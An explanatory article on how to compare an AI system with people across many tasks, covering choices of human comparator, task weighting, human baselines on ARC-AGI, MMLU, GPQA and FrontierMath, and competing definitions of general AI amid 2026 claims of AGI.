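# Comparing an AI system with one person across many tasks under equal time and tools

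## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Comparing an AI system with a human being across many kinds of work is a measurement problem in artificial intelligence research. In a simple version, an AI system and one person attempt the same four hundred tasks: a hundred each in geometry, tax advice, contract drafting and using software that is new to both. Both get the same amount of time and the same tools, and an examiner marks all the answers without knowing who produced them. The problem is to decide who did better and what the result shows.

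No single person is best at all four hundred tasks. A good accountant will do well on the tax questions but may not have touched geometry since school, while a mathematician has the opposite problem. Whether an AI system is "better than a human" therefore depends on which human it is compared with, and on several decisions about time, tools and marking that the testers must make before the test.

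### The terms

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, usually text into text. The person is compared with an AI system, because nobody uses a model on its own for work such as preparing a tax return. The system consists of the model, the instructions it runs under, the tools it can use (a web browser, a calculator) and the harness, which is the software that feeds the model inputs, manages its memory and lets it act. The harness can greatly affect the results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the harness let it keep, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

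A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. Testers cannot include every possible task, so they draw a sample. The task distribution is the set they draw from, together with the weight given to each task. Two benchmarks with equally good questions can rank the same AI system and person differently if one is mostly geometry and the other mostly tax.

An aggregate score is one number that combines the scores on all tasks, most often an average. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. An aggregate score is of little use here without a human baseline, because a raw percentage reflects the difficulty of the test as much as the ability of whoever takes it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Astra's scores as 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating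 a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (realistic office tasks) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automating workflows of several steps). The plain average of those four is 67.7%, but without people's scores on the same tests, it doesn't show how Astra compares with a person. Even Astra's lowest score, the 41.4% on AutomationBench, would beat a competent office worker's if that worker finished a third of the workflows in the same time.

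### One skill and many

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Chess avoids nearly all the difficulties of comparing a machine with a person. Players are ranked, so the best human was known, and because Kasparov could beat practically anyone else, a win over him counted as a win over everybody. Both sides played the same game under the same time limits, and total points decided the winner.

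The win also showed very little about anything except chess. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess served as a proxy for thinking until the match and mattered much less in arguments about intelligence afterwards. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) the same year. It caught on in the 2000s among researchers who thought that projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed their field to single tasks, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Loosely, AGI means a machine that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work.

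Breadth is a separate dimension from level of skill. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A contest over many skills involves both dimensions, and it has no single human champion, as chess had in Kasparov, because the best geometer and the best tax adviser are different people. An AI system could lose to each specialist in that person's own field and still beat each of them over the whole set of tasks.

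How bad this problem is depends on how uneven people's abilities are. If abilities lined up perfectly, the best geometer would also be the best tax adviser, and a contest across many skills would produce a single ranking of people, much as chess does. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions do tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute the pattern to an underlying "g factor". But Scientific American also reports researchers who reject that reading. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists and argues that abilities can trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Even if general intelligence does exist, a tendency to do well across tasks is too loose to put people in a single order. Training widens the gaps further, since the years someone spends becoming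 a good tax adviser are not spent on geometry.

### What the testers have to fix first

At least five choices have to be settled before a result means anything.

1. Who the person is. It could be an adult picked at random, a working professional or a world-class expert. One person who attempts every task is an individual comparator; a separate specialist for each task, or a panel whose members pool their answers, is a group of people, and a much harder opponent.
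2. What each side may spend. This is the resource budget, counted in hours, money, attempts or actions. Business Standard gives Astra about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, against 75 minutes for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. A limit of 45 minutes would presumably have cut off many of Sol's attempts and lowered its score, although the model would have been the same.
3. What tools each side may use. A tax adviser without her reference books and software is not the person her clients pay.
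4. Which tasks count, and for how much. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. When machines went on struggling to handle objects, Mitchell says, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world and shrank to what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. That change alone removed a large class of tasks on which nearly every adult would have won.
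5. How the scores become a verdict. One rule is to average. Another is to set a pass mark: Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, as AGI Society describes their proposal, named ten very different tasks and would take success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. A system that does seven of the ten superbly and cannot do the other three fails under that rule, however high its average.

An invented example shows how much one of these matters. Suppose the person in the opening test is an accountant, and the accountant and the AI system get these shares of each group right.

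| Group of 100 tasks | AI system | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 95% | 35% |
| Tax advice | 70% | 90% |
| Contract drafting | 75% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar software | 40% | 85% |

With equal weights, the AI system averages 70% and the accountant 67.5%, so the AI system wins. If the testers instead weight each kind of work by the time a small firm spends on it, geometry might get 10% and the other three groups 30% each. The accountant then wins by 74% to 65%, with the same answers. Choosing a different person could also change the result. At equal weights, an accountant who scored 46% in geometry instead of 35%, because they remembered slightly more of it from school, would average 70.25% and beat the AI system.

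The comparison can still be useful, because both verdicts in the example are correct. The first is about a test in which every subject counts the same, and the second is about a firm's working week. Someone who reports only "the AI system beat a human" leaves out the important part, which is how much each task counted.

### The claims of 2026

People in and around the AI industry have been making claims of roughly that form since September 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In the demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it looked for food and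 booked a tennis court. OpenAI said it could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement. These examples cover a broad range of tasks, but none includes a comparison with a particular person given the same time and software.

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. That may well be right as a prediction about what people will say, but it does not commit him to a threshold of his own. Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and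 added that no generally accepted test exists.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials for Astra, according to Business Standard. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Tech Trenches' blog post *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* adds that the launch left out results on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. If so, the omission proves nothing about Astra either way, as the post concedes, though GDPval would have been the natural place to look for support for a claim of AGI.

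The researchers Musser interviewed after the launch disagree about what counts as AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived years ago, when models acquired language and could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first.

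None of these positions depends on a disputed test score. Goertzel compares Astra with himself, working for as long as he likes. If the two took the four-hundred-task test with equal time, Astra could win by finishing more tasks because it is faster, even if it could do nothing that he can't. Agüera y Arcas requires a system to handle many kinds of task but hardly requires it to do them well. Bach in effect counts everything a system read in training as part of the resources it used.

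By the time thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, discussion had turned to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported on 23 November that the work had not been checked, but four days later *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) described it as machine-verified. Alpöge also wrote that he had guided Claude through the proof, so it was the work of a mathematician and an AI system together.

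Elon Musk took the result as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and no robot that came close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's retort that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, which is a fair point about the resource budget. Musk and LeCun each chose one kind of task and a human suited to it, a great mathematician for Musk and a teenager for LeCun, and neither said what other tasks the test would contain.

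Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has argued for generalizing from one task to many. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that the proof shows AI has passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that models elsewhere lacked know-how and context, never raw intelligence. This assumes that all intellectual work can be ranked by difficulty, with mathematics at the top. Astra's results fit that ranking badly, with near-perfect marks on research mathematics and 41.4% on office workflows, though Claude is a different model from Astra and the two tests have different scales. Examiners also mark finished work, so a contestant that lacks know-how loses marks even if it has the raw intelligence.

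Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, was more careful in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of a newer Claude model. He first defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do on a computer. He concluded that the model "almost" met this definition, because it was far above most people in some domains and well below them in others. It wrote a research paper that took less than an hour of his time and that he thought would have taken months of human work, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. Even with a fixed definition, Mollick used a different human standard for each task. He measured a video against an expert film-maker working in code, the research paper against second-year doctoral students, and a business plan against a team of MBA students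 at the end of a semester.

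## One person, a specialist for each task, or a pooled panel

In the invented test above, the accountant lost to the AI system at equal weights because of geometry. If the testers had also hired a mathematician who matched the AI system's 95% in geometry, and had counted her geometry answers instead of the accountant's, the human side would have averaged 82.5% against the AI system's 70%. But no single person would have earned that score, and the mathematician might have done badly on everything else.

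Some of the best-known human baselines in AI research replace the single person with a specialist for each task or a pooled panel. These baselines can differ from one person's score by tens of points, which is often more than the gap between that person and the AI system.

### Four human scores from one set of answers

Here s(j,i) is the score of person j on task i, from 0 to 100. We assume for now that every person attempts all m tasks and that the tasks count equally. A tester could then report at least four numbers as the human score.

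- **The average person.** Take the mean of s(j,i) over all people and all tasks.
- **The best single person.** Average each person's scores over the tasks, then take the highest of those averages: max over j of (1/m) Σᵢ s(j,i).
- **The specialist composite.** Take the highest score on each task, whoever got it, then average over the tasks: (1/m) Σᵢ max over j of s(j,i).
- **The pooled panel.** Count a task as solved if at least k of the people solve it, and report the share of tasks solved. Testers usually set k at one or two, though some use a majority vote instead.

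The second and third differ only in the order of the two steps, but the order matters. On each task, any one person's score is at most the highest score anyone got, so that person's average across tasks is at most the specialist composite. This includes the person with the highest average, so the best single person can never exceed the specialist composite. The same argument works with unequal weights, as long as none is negative. The two are equal only if one person comes top, alone or tied, on every task with positive weight.

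The pooled panel is less predictable. If every task is either solved or unsolved, a panel with k = 1 is the same as the composite, but a panel with k = 2 can score below the best single person. For example, it scores zero if one person solves every task and nobody else solves any.

A small example shows how far apart the numbers can be.

| | Geometry | Tax | Contracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
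| Geometer | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 |
| Tax adviser | 40 | 90 | 40 | 56.7 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 40 | 90 | 56.7 |
| Specialist composite | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| AI system | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The AI system beats each of the three people overall by 13.3 points, but on every task it loses to the specialist by 20 points. A client who could hire only one of the four for all her work should choose the AI system. If she could send each task to its specialist, she would get better work from the people, though she might still choose the AI system for its price.

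Pooling makes the result depend on the pass mark as well. With a pass mark of 80 points, each person passes one task, the three together pass every task (with k = 1), and the AI system passes none. With a pass mark of 60, the people's results stay the same, but the AI system passes every task.

In this example the gap between 56.7 and 90 comes from real specialization, but a gap can also arise among people of identical ability. Suppose ten people each have a 42% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others. Over a long test they will all average about 42%, and the best of them will barely be ahead. But all ten will fail a given puzzle only 0.4% of the time (0.58 to the tenth power), so 99.6% of the puzzles will be solved by at least one person, and 96% by at least two. A near-perfect panel can therefore consist of ten mediocre, interchangeable people, and adding more would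 raise its score without making any of them better.

### ARC-AGI-3: every game solved, most attempts failed

The 42% is a measured solve rate from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions described earlier, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation publishes. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. They were paid about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. They saw each game (called an "environment" in the benchmark) only once and had a single attempt at it. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives slightly different totals, with 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. A player had to finish every level of an environment to solve it.

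The foundation's main claim from this study is that humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two people finished each one, typically out of about ten who tried. This is a pooled panel with k = 2. The foundation also used this threshold to select environments, and it sent those with fewer than two solvers back to their developers or dropped them. As long as enough candidate environments passed, the human score had to be 100%.

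The rule shows that each game is humanly possible, which is what the foundation needed to know when it built the test. It is a much weaker measure of how hard the game is for a given person. If only one person in five can solve a game, there is still a 62% chance that at least two of ten players will solve it.

The foundation also published a table of plays and solves for the 25 public environments. It shows a total of 145 solves in 342 plays, or 42%. One environment accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the solves, so the figure rises to 45% if every environment counts equally. All ten people who played the easiest environment solved it, while two of the 14 who played the hardest did. In 15 of the 25 environments, most people who tried failed.

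Some players who were counted as failing still completed most of the levels. In the hardest game, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels. A score that gave credit for each completed level would put people well above 14% on that game.

None of these percentages is one person's score. According to the paper, participants got through about nine environments per session. At that pace the full set of 135 would take 15 sessions, or more than 22 hours, and nobody did that, so the study has no single person to compare an AI system with. If everyone had played all 25 public games, the best single person would have scored between the average and the composite, or between about 42% and 100%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

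Even as an estimate for the average person, 42% is shaky, and it isn't obvious whether it is too high or too low. The figure is inflated because the foundation had already removed the environments that almost nobody solved, and it left out the sessions of some participants who rushed through the games with little effort. The public environments are also easier than the private ones, on which AI systems get their official scores. But the figure is also reduced because staff prompted players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and earning $5 per solve gave players a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one.

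OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a second figure for the average person, 48%, estimated from the foundation's logs of people playing. This is close to 42% and 45%, but unlike them it is the benchmark's own score, which gives credit for single levels and depends on how few actions a player needs. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, which was 13.3%, or 38.3% with different software settings. So by the company's own estimate, its model still scored below the average tester in July 2026, though by much less than a comparison with "humans: 100%" would suggest.

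That comparison would be wrong anyway, because the two sides reach 100% differently. A single AI system has to finish every level of every environment, about as efficiently as the median person who finished that level. The human score is 100% if any two of about ten people finish each environment, and it can be a different two each time. An AI system that performed exactly like the average participant would score less than half as high as the human panel.

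The efficiency baseline is a composite of sorts too. It takes the median among players who completed a level, so it excludes those who got stuck. The ARC-AGI-3 team also tracks a "best first-run playthrough", which combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, even if a different player set each record. This is a specialist composite in the strict sense, but the official score does not use it.

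By September 2026, the average person was no longer hard for AI systems to beat. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both on private environments that are harder for people than the public ones. Both scores are above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for people on the easier public set, so it seems safe to conclude that Astra beats the average tester with either harness. Nobody has measured the best single tester, so it is unknown whether Astra's 62.7% beats that person's score.

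### The same gap on other tests

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, is one of the few cases where the same people attempted every task. In its static puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Two people attempted all 100 private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. A forum post on these baselines, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, adds that at least one of them solved each puzzle. The average of the two scores is therefore 97.5%, the best individual score is 98%, and the composite score is 100%.

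Pooling improves results far more for ordinary people. The post also cites an independent study of 1,729 crowd workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. With ten workers assigned to each puzzle, at least one solved it in 99% of cases.

For ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, the foundation set the standard it would later use for the games, which ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) states as "two people in two attempts or less". Going by the forum post's reading of a chart, more than 300 of the 1,417 puzzles tested seem to have failed this standard. The foundation removed them, and the leaderboard lists the human panel at 100%. If the foundation had kept them, the panel would have scored about 80%.

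The figures for individuals are much lower, and they depend on which puzzles are counted. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, recorded 13,405 attempts by 407 people, of which 62% succeeded. For the selected puzzles, the success rate was 66% when counted by test grid and 75% when grouped by puzzle. Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, reported an average of 60% at launch. According to the forum post, even this is too high for the puzzles used to rank AI systems on the leaderboard. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of those puzzles solved it, which is 53% at most.

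The post considers three explanations for why people fail so often on puzzles that the designers consider easy for humans. Some puzzles may have more than one defensible answer, so solving them takes luck. Some may need an insight that a competent person has or doesn't have. And some participants may not have tried very hard, since the $5 reward gave them a reason to move on.

The choice of comparator depends on which explanation is right. If lack of effort is the main cause, the 53% understates what one person can do, and the panel is a useful correction. If the puzzles are hard, 53% is about right and the panel's 100% comes mostly from having many people on it. Ambiguity, the third possibility, looks less likely to be a major cause now that Astra has reached 95.0% (the figure on OpenAI's launch page). That score is far above every estimate for the average person and five points below the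 panel's.

MMLU, a 2020 exam with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is an extreme case. In a collection of human baselines, the research group General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists scores of 34.5% for crowd workers, not much above the 25% expected from blind guessing, and 89.8% for specialists.

The human score of 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate by the team that made the test, and nobody ever achieved it. For questions from real professional exams, the team used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile. For subjects without such data, they made an educated guess. The result is a composite of specialists, some with guessed scores, that is as good at medicine as a top medical candidate, as good at law as a top law candidate, and so on through all 57 subjects. Charts of AI progress used this estimate as the human line for years. OpenAI did not list MMLU among the results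 it published for Astra.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, provides measured scores to replace the guesses. In the Policy Lab's collection, experts scored 81.2% in their own subject, or 69.7% in a later group that OpenAI recruited. People with similar training in other subjects scored 21.9%. The gap is wider because GPQA's selection process favoured questions that outsiders get wrong, but the pattern is the same as with the geometer, the tax adviser and the lawyer. On a test split evenly between three such subjects, one expert who scored 81.2% in their own subject and 21.9% in the other two would average 41.7%, while three experts who each answered only the questions in their own subject would average 81.2%. In 2023 or 2024, an AI system scoring 60% would have started an argument about which of these two averages was the human level. Astra scores 96.0%, which is above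 both, so the choice doesn't change the result on this test.

### When a team is the smallest unit

The human baseline for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath comes from teams rather than individuals. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI invited about forty subject experts and exceptional mathematics undergraduates to a contest at MIT. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, they worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 questions, with internet access.

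The AI system in the contest was OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the strongest on this benchmark. It beat the average team but scored lower than all eight teams combined, which had forty people in total. The Policy Lab lists the combined score as 35%, which corresponds to eight of the 23 questions.

Even the average team would very probably have outscored a single participant, because four or five people can divide the questions among themselves and check each other's work in the same 4.5 hours. AI systems would almost certainly beat the average team now, although Astra's 97.6% isn't directly comparable with the team's score because it is on the top tier, whose questions are different from most of those 23 and harder.

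### Whether to pool the machines as well

Pooling raises machines' scores as well as people's. In the first public contest on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the private puzzles. All the programs together solved 49%, according to Chollet and colleagues. They saw this as a flaw in the benchmark, because it meant that brute-force search could solve nearly half of the puzzles. They did not credit AI with a score of 49%, and the record stayed at 20%.

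That reading was right, because no existing program could solve 49% of the puzzles. Reaching that score would have required knowing in advance which program to use on each puzzle. The same reasoning applies to people, so comparing one AI system with a composite of people is unfair. On those private puzzles, the fair comparisons are 20% against 98% for the best single program and the best single person, or 49% against 100% for the two composites.

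When an AI system is close to human performance, the choice of human comparison can decide whether the system comes out ahead. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put groups of people on the same scale as AI models by treating each group as another model with benchmark scores. On technical and scientific tests, a "domain expert" scored 2.54 and a "committee of domain experts" scored 2.97. GPT-5, the strongest model in the Lab's database, scored 2.81, which is above the domain expert but below the committee.

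These positions are rough, because most of the groups had only two to four scores each. They also depended on which tests each group had taken. When the Policy Lab added common-sense benchmarks, the "average human" rose above the domain experts. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and had tested experts on difficult science. The experts would have done well on the common-sense questions too, but the method couldn't account for this because nobody had tested them on those questions.

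There is still a good argument for using the harder opponents. Someone with a tax problem goes to a tax adviser and someone with a contract goes to a lawyer, so an AI system that is said to replace both has to be compared with both. I expect the composite of specialists to be the natural choice for testing a claim about replacing professions, but it should use specialists a client can actually get, who are rarely the best in the sample.

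A claim to have beaten "a human" needs a different baseline, because neither a composite nor a panel is a human. The strictest baseline that fits the claim is the best single person. Of the baselines above, only those from ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles come from individuals who attempted the whole test. The better of the two people scored 98%, and the foundation has published almost nothing about who that was.

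## Which people the definitions of general AI choose

Anyone who defines AGI as human-level ability has to choose which people to compare it with, just as testers do. Early definitions left this choice open. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, point out that this description doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

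Three more recent proposals do specify whom to compare AI with: skilled adults, a well-educated adult, and a cross-section of adults who finished school. None uses the best single person. The choice also affects forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition.

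### Skilled adults, task by task

"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates an AI system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. It defines five levels of performance above Level 0 (no AI).

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
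| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Among narrow systems, the chess program Stockfish is at Level 5, while Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, is at Level 4. In September 2023 the team put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 among general systems because these were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

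From Level 2 upwards, "skilled" means having the skill being tested. On a test of English writing, for example, only adults who are literate and fluent in English count as skilled.

Under this rule, the share of all adults a system must beat varies from task to task. Suppose a share f of all adults have a skill, and everyone without it does worse than everyone with it. Then only the top 1 − q of skilled adults outperform a system at percentile q of that group, so the system beats a share 1 − f(1 − q) of all adults. If 95% of adults can read a bus timetable, a system has to beat 52.5% of all adults to be Competent at it (q = 0.5). If 2% can draft a contract, it has to beat 99%. A system that beat 98.5% of all adults at drafting contracts would still rank below three quarters of the people who can draft one.

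The bar also depends on who counts as having the skill. For tax advice, the group could be everyone who has ever filled in a tax return or only qualified advisers, whose median is much harder to match. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the framework needs to specify more fully how percentiles correspond to levels, and it lacks a set of tests that anyone could run. The framework also rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, although under the framework's own rule the comparison should have been with people who can draw.

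A Competent AGI has to reach Level 2 on "most" cognitive tasks. The team chose not to set a percentage, but expected it to be very high, though probably not 100%, since individual people are also uneven and are still generally intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the framework classes systems only as narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality instead.

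Most people would not qualify as Competent (Level 2), which requires reaching the median of skilled adults on most tasks. Half of the skilled adults at any task fall below that median, so even if every adult had every skill, the average adult would reach Level 2 on only half of the tasks. Someone who has a fifth of the skills, and is average at them, would reach it on about a tenth of the tasks.

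Level 2 thus compares the AI system with a composite of ordinary practitioners rather than top performers. In the earlier example, an AI system scored 70 on geometry, tax and contracts and beat all three specialists overall. If those specialists were typical of their fields, the system would fall short of Competent on every task. Level 5 compares the system with the full specialist composite, drawn from all of humanity.

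OpenAI's charter refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. Morris and colleagues match its definition to Level 4 on their scale, so on their reading an AI system would have to equal the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The t-AGI definition compares AI systems with human experts but limits the experts' time on each task.

### A well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a bar that looks much more like one person. AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", by which they mean abilities that such adults frequently have. They explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated people, which they regard as superhuman.

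The list of abilities in "A Definition of AGI" comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Basic science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
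| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
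| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing new memories. A total score can hide a zero like that, so the authors recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

The scores are also old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would score higher, especially on memory, but he highly doubted it would reach 100%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, so neither the scores nor Todd's guess is much of a guide to Astra.

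### Whether any adult would score 100%

The definition's appendices give pass marks for many of the tasks, so these marks can be checked against people's results. Some are lenient. In science, top marks on the American Advanced Placement exams (college-level exams for school pupils) in two of physics, chemistry and biology earn full points. In writing, 4 out of 6 on the essay section of a graduate-school entrance exam is enough.

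Other pass marks exclude most people by definition. To earn full points for induction, a person must score at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a test of finding rules in patterns, so only about one in ten people in the comparison group can do it. Well-educated adults presumably do better than that group, but many would still not earn full points.

Six more points come from fluency tasks, such as naming as many round objects as possible in a minute. Each point requires performing at least as well as the typical well-educated adult. If "typical" means the median, half of all well-educated adults fail any given task. One in 64 would pass all six if the results were independent, but people who do well on one such task tend to do well on others. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two tasks, the share who beat the median on all n tasks is 1/(n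 + 1), or one in seven for six tasks.

Some requirements are stranger. In one example, the AI system must recall a set of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours with at least 90% accuracy. In another, it must make a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. The paper acknowledges that people often need tools to produce complicated images, but it includes such tasks as a proxy for the ability to imagine things.

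A hypothetical lawyer with a good degree could lose 12 points. She loses 2 for being at the 75th percentile on Raven's matrices and 3 for scoring below the typical educated adult on three fluency tasks. She loses 2 more because she has forgotten all her calculus, 2 because she can't do competition-level algebra or geometry, 2 because she can't produce a realistic picture or a video, and 1 because she forgets too many words from the list. If she gets everything else right, she scores 88.

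Very few adults, if any, would score 100% without help. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this by explaining that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, rather than someone with a college degree. But that is a much higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests.

GPT-5's 57% therefore shows how far it is from a perfect score, but we don't know how far it is from an actual adult. Compared with the lawyer, it would be 31 points behind instead of 43, which is still a real gap. She loses a few points in many areas, whereas GPT-5 lost all ten points for storing new memories, which nearly every adult does every day.

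### A cross-section of adults who finished school

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind count this definition among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Three of them, including Legg, also co-wrote "Levels of AGI". They propose a three-stage protocol that includes testing people to get those comparisons.

1. Testers give the AI system a broad suite of tasks that covers ten cognitive faculties. They keep the tasks private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. The tasks vary in format and in how hard people find them.
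2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its ability profile.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these.

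The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This is meant to capture a wide range of human ability while including only people with the knowledge that usually comes with adulthood and schooling. Unlike in "Levels of AGI", the comparison group stays the same for every task, so the percentile for legal knowledge includes people who have never read a contract.

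The paper describes three possible profiles instead of setting one pass mark for AGI. A system below the median person on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least 50% of the sample, according to the paper. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of faculties.

A system just above the median on each of the ten faculties beats 50% of the sample on each one, but it can be a different half each time. The share of people it beats on all ten is smaller. That share would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven with the bell curves and 0.5 correlation assumed earlier. It would reach half only if people ranked in the same order on all ten faculties. The share of people who are above the median on all ten is the same.

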